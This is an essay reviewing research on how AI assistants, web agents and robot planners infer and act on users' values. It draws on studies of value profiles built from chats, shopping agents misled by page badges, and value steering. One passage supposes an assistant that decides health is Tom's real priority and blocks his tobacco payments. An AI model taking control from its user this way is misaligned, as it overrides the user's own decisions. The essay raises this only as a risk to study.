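Tom says he values his health, but he smokes. He isn't necessarily being inconsistent, because he may value his health and still care more about the pleasure or calm that smoking gives him. He may instead care more about his health but be unable to stop, or he may say he values it only because people expect him to. His smoking alone doesn't show which of these explanations is true.

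An assistant that treated his behaviour as proof of what he wants would order more cigarettes before he ran out. But failing to reach a goal does not show that someone wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against treating behaviour as proof in this way when they discuss revealed preference, the economic theory that infers what people want from what they choose.

The assistant could instead treat Tom's saying that he wants to stop as evidence of his aim, and when and where he smokes as evidence of what prevents him from reaching it. If he smokes mainly with colleagues during breaks, a companion for a short walk might help more than another reminder that smoking harms his lungs. If he says that he enjoys smoking and doesn't want help, the assistant has no good reason to assume that he is secretly struggling.

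Some behaviour supports the view that Tom wants to stop smoking, such as buying nicotine patches or avoiding the pub where he usually smokes. But this reading also depends on the normative assumption that people don't usually spend money and effort trying to give up something they are happy to do. The designer could state such assumptions openly and let Tom reject them. Another might be that what he says about smoking when he is calm counts for more than what he does during a craving.

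The assistant also has to allow for its own influence on the person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the products. An assistant might suggest a cigarette break every afternoon and count each one Tom takes as evidence that he values smoking. It should record which choices it prompted and give them less weight.

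Overconfidence about Tom's mistakes carries a different danger. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person pursues their aims badly, a program designed to serve those aims, as it infers them, could achieve them better by taking control away from the person. If Tom's assistant concluded that health was his real priority, it might block his payments at the tobacconist. Because the evidence is so ambiguous, the assistant should offer to help him stop smoking and let him decide.

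## Reading values from conversation

Tom's smoking does not show whether he wants to stop, but he might mention that he does while chatting about something else. People who talk to a chatbot every day tell it about their jobs, families and plans, so a language model could build a record of their values without watching them or giving them a questionnaire. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, built such records for 20 people and asked them what they thought of the records.

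### A month of chatting with Day

The researchers recruited the participants through their own networks. The participants were 20 to 29 years old, came from 15 cultural backgrounds, and included students, historians and a café worker. Each texted Day, a chatbot that ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4 and was told to act like a human friend. On average they sent 159 messages over 24 days. They talked about video games, Thai food and a rodeo, but also about burnout and guilt over a PhD. Other people were the most common subject (23% of topics), followed by lifestyle, leisure, work, education and culture.

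Yun and colleagues wanted values to emerge from ordinary talk, so Day's basic instructions don't mention values. But before each session, another model read the earlier chats and wrote a strategy for Day. In one of the two prompts for this, the researchers asked about the person's "core motivations, fears, values". People may therefore have revealed more about their values to Day than they would to an ordinary assistant.

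Participants also answered a 57-item questionnaire about Schwartz's 19 narrower values and wrote three questions they would ask a potential friend. In a 90-minute video interview, they then examined three outputs that language models had produced from their chats and discussed what seemed right or wrong.

### A map of what someone talks about

The Topic-Context Graph is a diagram of a person's conversations. A model built it by reading the chats in short, overlapping stretches, picking out topics and linking each one to areas of life such as work or leisure. It also scored how positive or negative the person sounded, from −7 to +7, and wrote a reason for the score. Clicking on a topic showed the messages used as evidence.

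Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that the graph was accurate, and several liked seeing connections they had not noticed while chatting. However, the graph mainly shows topics and feelings, which do not directly reveal a person's values. For example, someone who complains about work every evening may care about leisure, achievement or fair treatment.

Most of the errors participants found came from gaps in the conversations. One pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the system would base its whole impression of her on it. Another noticed that the system ranked technology and maths above subjects he had never discussed.

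### Answering as the user

Next, a model answered five questions as if it were the participant. One was about wealth, one was about whether community or individual freedom matters more, and three were the participant's own questions for a potential friend. Participants saw four answers to each question and rated each from 1 to 6 on how much it was like them, without knowing how the model had produced it.

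| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random questionnaire scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Answers based on a month of chats did much better than random ones but only slightly better than answers based on the 57-question questionnaire, and on wealth they did no better. The main advantage of the chats was personal detail. One woman said an answer felt personal because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights.

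The ratings combine what an answer says with how it sounds, so a familiar tone could raise the score of a wrong opinion. Tone could also spoil an answer, as when the model used an Italian phrase the participant said she would never use.

One participant's own question was about her Myers-Briggs personality type. The model answered INFJ, an introverted type, but she said she was the extroverted equivalent. She thought the guess was fair, since Day knew her only from a chatroom. The paper prints an example that matches her question, in which the wrong answer is rated 6 out of 6.

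### Explaining the profile

Finally, a model used the chats to fill in the 57-item questionnaire as if it were each participant. For every item it gave a score, a level of confidence and a written reason in the first person. Participants compared a chart of these scores with a chart of their own scores, again without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred their own chart and five preferred the model's. One of the five realised that she had misread some of the questions.

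The model's scores matched people's own exactly 30% of the time and were within one point 64% of the time. Random guessing would come within one point between a third and a half of the time, so the 64% is less impressive than it sounds. This is clearest for independent thinking, where the model was within one point on 75% of items but its agreement with participants, corrected for chance, was 0.01 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model had probably learned only that most people say they value thinking for themselves.

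The written reasons showed that some of the model's scores rested on weak evidence. One participant had rated being wealthy 5, but the model rated it 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab for lunch. "Why is this related to wealth?" he asked. "It feels super forced." A cheap lunch could equally be a sign that someone is saving money. Another participant had joked about living "as if I'm embarrassed to exist". The model concluded with 95% confidence that avoiding shame was extremely important to her and rated it 6, but she had rated it 3.

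### Who was convinced

After the interview, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values. The question was about AI in general, so some of the 13 may not have thought the system had understood their own values.

People were persuaded by explanations that drew on several parts of their lives. One man gave national security a score of 5 out of 6. He had never discussed the subject directly, but the model gave the same score by combining his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He was impressed that it had not chosen 6.

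Participants objected when the model exaggerated their values. It rated another man's desire for power over people at 5 because he liked to provoke reactions from the chatbot, but he had rated it at 2 and said he was only curious. Participants also objected when the model relied on passing remarks or assumed they didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned.

### What does agreement prove?

People often accept a description of themselves as accurate when it is vague enough to fit almost anyone, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) suggests this is one reason people on Chinese social media find fortune-telling by language models "scarily" accurate. Flattery may also make the readings seem accurate. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) found that 61% of posts about the practice were positive, while some critics complained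 that the models cater to what users expect. In Yun and colleagues' study, answers based on random values still scored around the middle of the scale, and some participants said this was because the answers were nice or general.

A fluent explanation can also change the opinion it is supposed to match. One participant had scored the security of his country 5, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. When he read the reason, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or the explanation may have led him to dismiss a value he holds. His agreement can't show which happened, because he gave it after reading the explanation.

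A conversation may affect someone's values even if it is not about them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 adults gave advice on three dilemmas and answered a values questionnaire after each one. Before advising on one of the dilemmas, some discussed it with a chatbot, while the others read a fixed AI-written reply. Talking to the chatbot temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a more personal focus. A chatbot that measures values through conversation may therefore slightly alter them.

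The best safeguard against these problems is to record people's views before they see the profile. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) did this with 18 people who uploaded their messages to friends, family and colleagues. A model rated the values each person expressed in each relationship. Before seeing the results, participants answered questions such as whether they showed more concern for achievement towards one contact than towards another. When neutral answers were excluded, participants agreed with the model about the direction of the difference 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The questions covered only the largest differences the model had found, so it may do worse on smaller ones.

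*Value Faces* also has the model mark a value "no data" when the conversation contains no evidence about it. In early tests without this option, models gave low scores to values that had not come up.

### When people can see the evidence

Showing people the evidence for a profile lets them correct it as well as be persuaded by it. In Koo and colleagues' study, a woman was surprised by a high score for self-direction in her messages to her boss. After rereading them, she realised how much freedom her boss gave her. A man rejected a low score for universalism because the model had taken a joke with his mother literally. Another denied that concern for the group had led him to finish a task, saying he "just wanted to get things done".

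These corrections are more informative than general approval because they identify a particular message and what the model got wrong about it. Yun and colleagues suggest making explanations less smooth by including reasons against each conclusion and showing how uncertain it is. An assistant could also ask for the user's own view first, which would take more of the user's time but make their agreement more informative.

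Even a well-supported profile may apply to only part of someone's life. One man led one group project and was an ordinary member of another. His messages expressed more power and less benevolence in the project he led, and he attributed the difference to his role. A profile drawn from chats with a single assistant could easily miss such differences.

### Predicting choices

A stronger test would be to build a profile, keep it hidden from the user and use it to predict the user's choices over the following weeks. The test should include choices that people with different priorities would make differently, like Nadia's between the paid bicycle and the free bus. The profile should also predict better than another person's profile or a simple record of the user's past choices. Yun and colleagues compared their profiles with a questionnaire, not with later choices.

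*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) ran part of this test using people's ratings instead of conversations. One model used examples of each person's ratings to write a summary of their values, and another used the summary to predict how they would rate other items. The summaries kept more than 70% of the useful information in the examples. Predicting directly from the examples worked better, but a user can read and correct a summary in plain words. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) suggests that writing the summary is the hard part. Models picked the matching option 95% of the time when told which value a user preferred, but struggled to work out the value from a pattern of preferences.

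Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, compared predictions with real choices made after a conversation. Forty-two students played a game in which both players gain from cooperating but either can gain more by betraying the other. They played six rounds against each of five chatbots and could talk with it before every round. Eight language models then predicted the students' choices. Each model's score was how often it rated cooperation as more likely in a round where the student cooperated than in one where the student did not. Guessing would score 50%.

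| Information given to the models | Score |
|---|---|
| Earlier choices | 80% |
| Conversation | 70% |
| Both | 79% |

Adding conversation to the record of earlier choices therefore did not detectably improve predictions. The models also gave too much weight to what students said. In rounds where students broke a promise, adding that round's conversation to the choices made earlier in the game cut the models' accuracy from 65% to 17%. Predictions improved when the researchers added a list of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds.

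The students had a reason to mislead their opponents, which people rarely have with their own assistant. The models also predicted moves in a game without using a value profile. Still, an assistant could usefully keep a similar list. If Tom says he will stop smoking on Monday, it could note whether he did.

A correct prediction that Tom will smoke would not show that he wants to, so a fair test would also include asking people later which of their choices they still stand by.

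### Who else could use the profile

A record of someone's values could help a company or a political campaign influence them. Someone who puts security first, for example, may be easy to frighten into buying insurance. Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for steering people by appearing to understand them. Seventeen of their 20 participants worried about companies creating value profiles, although 14 had not felt uneasy about seeing AI analyse their own conversations.

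*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 18 regular ChatGPT users, who judged 215 inferences a model had drawn from their chat histories. They rated 77% of these accurate and were mostly comfortable with them, though 14 people disliked at least one. Their comfort depended heavily on who would use the information. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that take actions on the user's behalf. The last figure matters most for a personal assistant, which may deal with shops, clinics and travel companies. The assistant could tell a restaurant that its user wants a vegetarian meal without passing on the religious or environmental values behind the request.

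Users do not always welcome accurate inferences. They thought that 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not useful for the system to have. One woman accepted an inference about how she plans things but could not see what use the system would have for it.

Chatbots already store sensitive information. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had saved about its users and found that 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. Just over half of the users had at least one memory in the law's most protected categories, which include health, religion and political opinions. A value profile could reveal such things even if the user never stated them. It can also expose people who never agreed to take part, such as a mother whose daughter complains to the chatbot about her politics.

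*Value Faces* limits these risks by replacing names with labels before the analysis and running the model on the university's own system rather than sending messages to a commercial one. For the research data, Koo and colleagues kept only the numerical results and deleted the messages. A personal assistant would have to keep some messages so that its user can check the evidence. Someone who sees a low score for wealth, for example, needs to be able to find the remark about the kebab. The assistant could keep only the few messages that support each entry, store them on the user's device, and delete them when the user removes the entry.

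## Language-model assistants on errands and websites

An assistant with no profile of its user still makes choices that depend on values. If Nadia asks it to buy a fruit basket and doesn't mention price or local farmers, it has to choose the seller itself. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) studies what language models do in this situation.

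Researchers gave 30 everyday tasks to 100 adults in the United States and to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model did every task 100 times with no memory of earlier attempts, so they could compare the full range of answers. All six models differed significantly from people on 21 of the tasks, and at least some of the models differed from each other on 27.

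| Choice | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy fruit from a farmers' market for $50 instead of a chain store for $45 | 76% | Claude 100%, the other five at most 5% |
| Pay $15 instead of $12.50 for a battery because the shop doesn't sell customers' data | 70% | All six 100% |
| Book the greenest of four flights, at extra cost | 28% | Llama 3.1 and Claude about 50%, the others 0–17% |
| Keep a quotation from the Quran when making an email more professional | 46% | Gemini 0%, Claude 27%, the other four always or almost always |

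The models' choices don't fit a simple ranking of values. Five of them almost never paid 11% more for fruit from a farmers' market but always paid 20% more for privacy.

Another task was to calculate a restaurant bill, including a tip. People tipped 19.1% on average, close to the 20% typical in the United States. GPT-3.5 averaged 9.0%, GPT-4o 13.1% and Gemini 18.9%. Gemini's tips still differed significantly from people's because the test compared all the tips, not just the averages.

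The researchers later checked whether details of the prompts had produced these results, using two tasks for each check. Rewording the request changed little. Naming Japan as the setting lowered the tips only slightly, although tipping is considered rude there. But all six models made substantially different choices when the order of the options changed, though no order made their choices similar to people's. A model that buys from the chain store may therefore be responding to the store's place in the list as well as to the price.

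The human figures also call for some caution, because participants were not spending their own money and may have noticed the ethical theme and picked the more admirable option.

### Why the average person is the wrong target

A model whose answers matched the human figures could still serve its users badly. Arunasalam and colleagues point out that if 60% of people would choose a greener product, an assistant should find out whether its own user would, rather than choose it 60% of the time.

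In the case of the fruit basket, if the survey answers reflect what people really want, an assistant that always bought from the market would be wrong for 24% of users. An assistant that chose the market at random 76% of the time would reproduce the human figures exactly, but it would be wrong for 36% of users (0.76 × 0.24 + 0.24 × 0.76).

The spread of human answers is more useful than the average because it shows when an assistant needs to ask. No participant gave high priority to non-work emails such as an invitation to coffee, so ranking them low is a fairly safe default. People were almost evenly divided over the Quran quotation, so any fixed rule would be wrong for nearly half of them. Among the models, only GPT-4o and Gemini occasionally asked the user a question, about the size of the tip or the user's interest in particular shares.

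### Newer models and more personal data

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones also have defaults that affect their answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether a model's own preferences influence its answers. In a task about choosing activities, these preferences influenced GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly without acknowledgement, but not Claude models at their highest reasoning setting. In a task about a bet involving donations, the influence was much stronger in Claude and Gemini models than in GPT-5.5. A user therefore can't avoid the problem by picking one company's model.

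The order of options also affects what an assistant chooses. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopper chose the first product it saw in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the sellers' cues had little influence.

An assistant with access to a user's emails may rely less on defaults, but its recommendations can then vary with the user's wealth. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models identical requests from 32 invented users with different finances, jobs, health and circumstances. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for health insurance.

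Some agents did this even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. One agent read three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although an economy ticket cost $91. Income is a poor substitute for a record of values, since a rich person may care a lot about thrift. Blocking access to financial information removed most of the gap, but blocking information about the user's job did not, and it widened GPT-5.5's gap on insurance by 40%.

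### Telling a web agent what matters

The obvious remedy is to tell the assistant what its user values. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested this with web agents, which use a language model to click, type and search in a browser. They built copies of six websites, including Amazon, Google Flights and Airbnb, and gave the agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk, finding a café to work in and renting a car.

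Three of the agents used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the fourth was OpenAI's Operator. Each prompt described a user called Sarah in one of three ways:

- with a broad value: universalism, frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition or innovation;
- with a more specific preference: saving money, vegan products, luxury, self-service, health or local businesses;
- with neither, as a baseline.

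About three-quarters of the runs reached the final page. That left 220 with a value, 152 with a preference and 55 with neither.

Broad values and preferences both changed what the agents did. Agents given a broad value usually worked out what it meant on the page. When told that Sarah valued tradition, the DeepSeek agent decided to look for family-owned or long-established cafés and read the descriptions for signs of them. Agents given a preference usually went straight to a search or a filter. When told that she wanted to save money, the GPT-4o agent searched for "discount headphones" and set a price limit. Agents with a broad value tended to compare more options, while those with a preference tended to finish sooner.

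Agents have more room for weak reasoning when they interpret a value than when they follow a specific preference. When the page had nothing that clearly fitted innovation, an agent could justify organic milk as innovative. Specific preferences did not always prevent weak reasoning, as agents mostly treated doing a task online as enough to satisfy a wish for self-service.

Runs with the same instruction shared more of their action sequences than runs with different instructions, but the overlap was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.17 for the same instruction and 0.08 for different instructions.

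Without instruction, the agents favoured cheap and highly rated products. The headphones they bought were around the 9th percentile for price, the milk around the 28th and the shoes around the 42nd. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe these defaults as frugality and conformity. The evidence is thin because the 55 runs were spread over 14 tasks, or about four per task.

### When the page outweighs the prompt

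Six of the tasks had pages with badges for discounts, bestsellers and popular choices. On average, agents given a value took far fewer steps on these pages.

| Agent | Steps without badges | Steps with badges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek | 5.36 | 3.14 |
| Claude | 6.36 | 3.40 |
| Operator | 4.62 | 3.83 |

The difference was significant for every agent except Operator, and agents given a preference showed the same pattern. When Sarah valued frugality, agents consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even if similar ones without a badge cost less, and then described the purchase as frugal.

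Ordinary features of a page could also lead agents to neglect a value. Some agents wrote that they planned to find a traditional café, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and picked the first result without checking whether it was traditional.

The difference in steps remained when the researchers allowed for the type of task, but part of it may come from the tasks themselves, since the badges appeared on only some of them and shopping took fewer steps than renting a car. The researchers also found that runs whose outcome fitted the instruction took 1.77 more steps on average than those whose outcome didn't. They describe this as a medium-to-large effect that accounts for 13% of the variation in steps, but their test statistic implies only about 3%. Making an agent take more steps would not necessarily improve its choices.

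In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the page from that of the task. They built nine online marketplaces, each in a neutral version and a version that steered shoppers towards products the site favoured. The request, products and final prices were the same in both. One product in each task was best on everything the user had asked for, so the right answer did not depend on how anyone weighed the preferences.

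Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time on the neutral sites and 17.3% of the time on the sites that steered them. Moving one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the steering version of a general store rose from 51.7% to 90.0%. But on the steering version of a larger store with 2,112 products, even the high-reasoning version never found the best one, and it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results every time.

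In another of their tests, users asked for two qualities, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, without saying which mattered more. Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned quality in 45 of 50 runs. When the researchers reversed the order, it again favoured the first-mentioned quality, in 41 of 50 runs. An assistant might similarly treat the first value in Nadia's profile as her most important one.

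Li and colleagues reduced these failures by making the agent write down the user's aims before browsing and check its choice against them before buying. In the larger store, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 0% to 80%. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, improved much less, reaching only 4.2% in the ordinary store.

### When one value always wins

Giving each value a number would avoid confusion over order, but a model may still handle the numbers crudely. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to play an IT worker who scores 0.9 for self-direction and lower for hedonism. The worker has spent a long day debugging, has eaten chips and a heavy burger, and feels groggy and stressed. He or she can spend the evening at the gym, eat a late meal, sleep or go to a bar with friends.

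Across 100 trials, GPT-4o chose the gym almost every time when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and 93% of the time when it was 0.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model gives too much weight to the strongest value and too little to the situation, since even very self-directed people often rest after an exhausting day. A hand-built system could record exhaustion as a contextual factor, as John's app records rain.

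They present the example as preliminary, and the scenario itself may have encouraged GPT-4o to choose the gym, whatever the scores were. The answer they print gives the day of sitting and junk food as the reason for that choice. They also didn't ask real people with similar values what they would do.

Their larger experiments, which provide stronger evidence, used 1.1 million records of reviews, online comments and visits to places from 15,571 people, and a language-model tool that estimated people's values from such records. When they prompted a model to reason about a person's values before acting, the simulated population became less varied than the real one, and more rounds of reasoning made this worse. After eight rounds, the spread of values was about half that among real people.

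The architecture they propose separates suggesting actions from judging them:

1. They train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on records of what people actually did.
2. The model suggests several actions for the person's situation and values.
3. A separate program, the verifier, scores how well each action fits those values in that situation.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

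The verifier learns from real combinations of situation, values and behaviour. If the language model checked its own suggestions, it could accept the same exaggerated behaviour it tends to produce. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on people whose records they had left out of training.

| Method | Correct star rating | Correct type of next place | Spread of values compared with real people |
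|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini playing the person | 35% | 5% | 10% wider |
| GPT-4o-mini with four rounds of reasoning about values | 42% | 2% | 41% narrower |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on real behaviour | 43% | 23% | 28% wider |
| Trained model with the verifier | 47% | 32% | 1% wider |

Training accounts for much of the improvement, especially in predicting places, and the verifier adds 4 and 9 percentage points. The figures in the last column are averages over ten values, so too much variety in one value can offset too little in another. For example, the 10% in the first row includes achievement, where the spread is two and a half times the real width, and power, where it is about a third of the real width.

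The system also differs from a personal assistant because it succeeds when it does what the person would have done. An accurate simulation of Tom would therefore keep buying cigarettes. An assistant could use the same two-stage design, but its verifier would need to learn from choices that people still endorsed later.

### The value-action gap in written advice

Models also depart from values they have just stated. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), the highest agreement between stated values and chosen actions was GPT-4o-mini's 0.653, on a scale up to 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly scored below 0.25.

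In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether reasoning closes this gap. They collected 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice. For each one, a model stated which of Schwartz's ten values the advice should encourage or discourage. It then wrote the advice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning. The table shows how closely the advice agreed with the stated values in a sample of 500 situations. Random answers would score about 0.30.

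| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Reasoning lowered agreement in three of the four models. Stimulation, power or achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. Checking and rewriting the finished advice improved agreement more than correcting the reasoning did.

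This seems to conflict with the shopping results, where more reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but the models and tasks are different. A shopper can use extra reasoning to compare prices and notice hidden charges, and there is one right answer. An adviser has to decide how much each value should count, and mentioning a value while reasoning doesn't ensure that it affects the advice.

Acting on a value also seems harder for a model than recognising one. Huang and colleagues found that models did worse when told to act as someone with a particular value than when asked to identify which response expressed that value.

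### How much a profile in the prompt adds

A value profile changes a model's answers, but a complete profile can work less well than a short selection from it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used questionnaire results from 152 real people and had a model advise each of them on situations where values conflict. They then measured the correlation between the order of values in the advice and the person's own order.

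| Information given to the model | Match |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and politics | 0.13 |
| Full profile of 19 values | 0.29 |
| Values selected for the question | 0.37 |
| Selected values, plus extra training for those values | 0.52 |

To choose which values the prompt names, a program rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies this by how far the person rates the value above or below their own average. Suppose Nadia asks whether to take a better-paid job far from her parents. If achievement scores +0.4 with relevance 1, and benevolence +1.0 with relevance 0.5, the products are 0.4 and 0.5. Even if her concern for nature scores +1.5, the program leaves it out because its relevance is 0. The prompt names the two values with the highest products, along with up to two relevant values that she rates below her own average.

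The match was weakest for people who put power or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that these priorities conflict with the cautious, considerate manner that models have by default. Readers also noticed little improvement, rating the presence of the selected values at 4.62 out of 6 in the tailored advice and 4.44 in the ordinary advice. The study tested only written advice, so it can't show whether the selected values would still shape a model's choices on a web page full of discount badges.

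A personal profile may also add little to a record of what the user does. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could predict the everyday preferences of 42 real people by choosing from four options. The models averaged 34.8% with no information and 47.2% with several weeks of daily logs. Adding a personal profile raised the average by only 3.5 points. The comparison may favor the logs, because about half their entries were synthetic and some of those were written to reflect the person's preferences.

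*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared instructions with past choices more directly. In the study, 267 people made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of their later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the instructions. Two earlier choices alone predicted later choices as well as the instructions did. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the full set of choices, so people's main difficulty was putting their preferences into words.

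These averages hide large differences between people. Past choices worked better for about half of people, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two worked equally well for the rest. When people decided which of the two to give the agent, they picked the better one no more often than they would have by chance. An assistant could make that decision for Nadia by testing both against choices she has already made.

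## Household robots told which value to put first

A household robot comes into a hallway where someone has spilled water. A woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could put safety first and mop up before anyone slips, or put her feelings first and try to comfort her, and neither choice is clearly wrong.

*RobotValues*, a test by Jongwook Han, Hyeongjin Kim and Yohan Jo, opens with this example and contains thousands of similar choices. It examines vision-language models, which process both images and text. In a robot, such a model can act as the planner, deciding what to do next while other software controls the movements. The researchers examined which values planners favour when nobody tells them what to prioritise. They also tested value steering, which means instructing a planner to put a named value first. A web agent that follows the wrong value may buy the wrong headphones,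 whereas a robot would act on it in someone's home, often in front of other people.

### Scenes written by language models

Collecting pictures of such moments in real homes would be slow and would intrude on people's privacy, so the researchers generated the scenes with AI. Each scene starts from one respondent to the World Values Survey, plus a room and a time of day. One of these respondents is a 53-year-old woman in a Libyan city who works part time and lives in a household of three with a parent-in-law. The rest of the process has five steps:

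1. A language model invents a moment when a robot, busy with an ordinary chore, faces a choice that reasonable people could disagree about.
2. It proposes 17 actions, one for each of 17 values and norms from earlier research on robots, such as dignity, honesty and efficiency.
3. It writes a short first-person reaction to each action for everyone affected, and marks whether they would support it, oppose it, have mixed feelings or not mind.
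4. From these reactions, a model names the value that each action mainly serves, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence". Another model sorts these labels into ten broad norms.
5. An image model draws the scene from the robot's point of view.

The reactions matter because the same action can serve different values. Turning off a light may save energy in one home and help a baby fall asleep in another. But no real person supplied a reaction, and the list of those affected always includes the robot, so a label can depend partly on a reaction that a model wrote for the robot.

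At each stage, GPT-5.4-mini answered yes-or-no questions about quality, such as whether the robot could carry out the action and whether the reactions supported the value. A single "no" meant rejection. One researcher spent about 30 hours checking the remaining 10,073 images, roughly 11 seconds each, and removed 1,366 with faults such as malformed bodies. This left 8,707 of the 16,000 planned scenes, with 59,612 actions in total, or about seven per scene.

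Two of the researchers checked the automatic filter on about 100 samples from each stage. Their agreement with the filter on individual questions averaged between 0.88 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the written scenarios, the decision that counted was whether a scenario passed every question, and the researchers often disagreed with the filter about that, with agreement of only 0.68.

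The finished set also covers some values much better than others. Safety accounts for 27% of the 59,612 actions, while only 105 actions serve power, hedonism or stimulation in Schwartz's scheme. The test therefore provides very little evidence about how a robot would help a user who, like Vera, sometimes wants a pizza for pleasure.

### What planners choose by default

The researchers tested ten models used in robotics. Each model chose an action for every scene five times, with the actions in a different order each time. A choice counted as a win for the value of the chosen action over the values of the actions it rejected. From these wins, the researchers estimated a strength *w* for each value, using a standard model in which value *i* beats value *j* with this probability:

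wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If safety had a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1, for example, safety would win three times out of four.

Safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) consistently ranked high, and consideration for people's feelings ranked high in many models. Privacy and security (here, safeguarding sensitive information) ranked low in several models.

Whether this order is a fault depends on who lives in the house. The researchers cite studies in which people worry about privacy around household robots, but they did not ask people to make the same choices as the models. The residents and carers whom Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed might well have agreed that safety should come first when someone could get hurt, but someone who receives private visitors or leaves medical letters on the table might disagree. A default that suits most households would be acceptable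 if other households could change it.

### Asking for a different value

To test value steering, the researchers named a value and counted how often the model chose an action that served it. The table gives the range across the ten models.

| Instruction | Value matches the default choice | Value conflicts with the default choice |
|---|---|---|
| Broad value, such as privacy | 65–80% | 13–25% |
| Specific value, such as supporting an older person's independence | 61–79% | 16–31% |
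| Random choice, for broad values | About 35% | About 20% |

Six of the ten models did worse than random choice when told to prioritize a broad value that conflicted with their usual choice. The instruction still had some effect, because a model that ignored it completely would keep its usual choice, which by definition serves a different value in these cases, and score close to zero. The models chose the right action only about one time in five, and otherwise kept their usual choice or switched to another wrong action.

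All ten models did better in conflicting cases when the instruction named a specific value. The improvement may be larger than it looks, because fewer actions fit a narrow label, so random choice would probably score lower. This suggests that users would do better to say "don't read the letters on the table" than "respect my privacy". But they would then have to foresee each situation, which a general value was supposed to spare them.

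The models may have failed because they didn't understand which action served which value. The researchers tested this by showing a model an action and asking which value it served. Models that answered correctly followed the instruction more often, but still succeeded in only 16–29% of conflicting cases. A planner may therefore recognise that knocking before entering serves privacy and still not knock. Huang and colleagues found the same gap between recognising a value and acting on it in models that gave written advice.

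### Training a planner to follow the instruction

The researchers then further trained one of the smallest models, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 70% of the scenes to pick the action that served a named value. On scenes held back from training, its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. Its accuracy across all cases was also 78%, so the gap between instructions that matched its defaults and those that conflicted with them had almost disappeared. A model with only 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) can evidently learn to override its defaults, so size alone can't explain the earlier failures.

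However, the same process produced both the training and test scenes, so the model may partly have learned how that process uses its labels, such as what it counts as accommodation rather than consideration. Two outside tests, neither of which involved robots, showed much smaller gains. In one, the model had to choose a written reply that expressed a named Schwartz value, and its accuracy rose from 48.0% to 53.5%. In the other, it rated survey statements, and the researchers measured how far naming a value moved its ratings in the direction found in people. That score rose from 0.215 to 0.281.

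### Do larger models do better?

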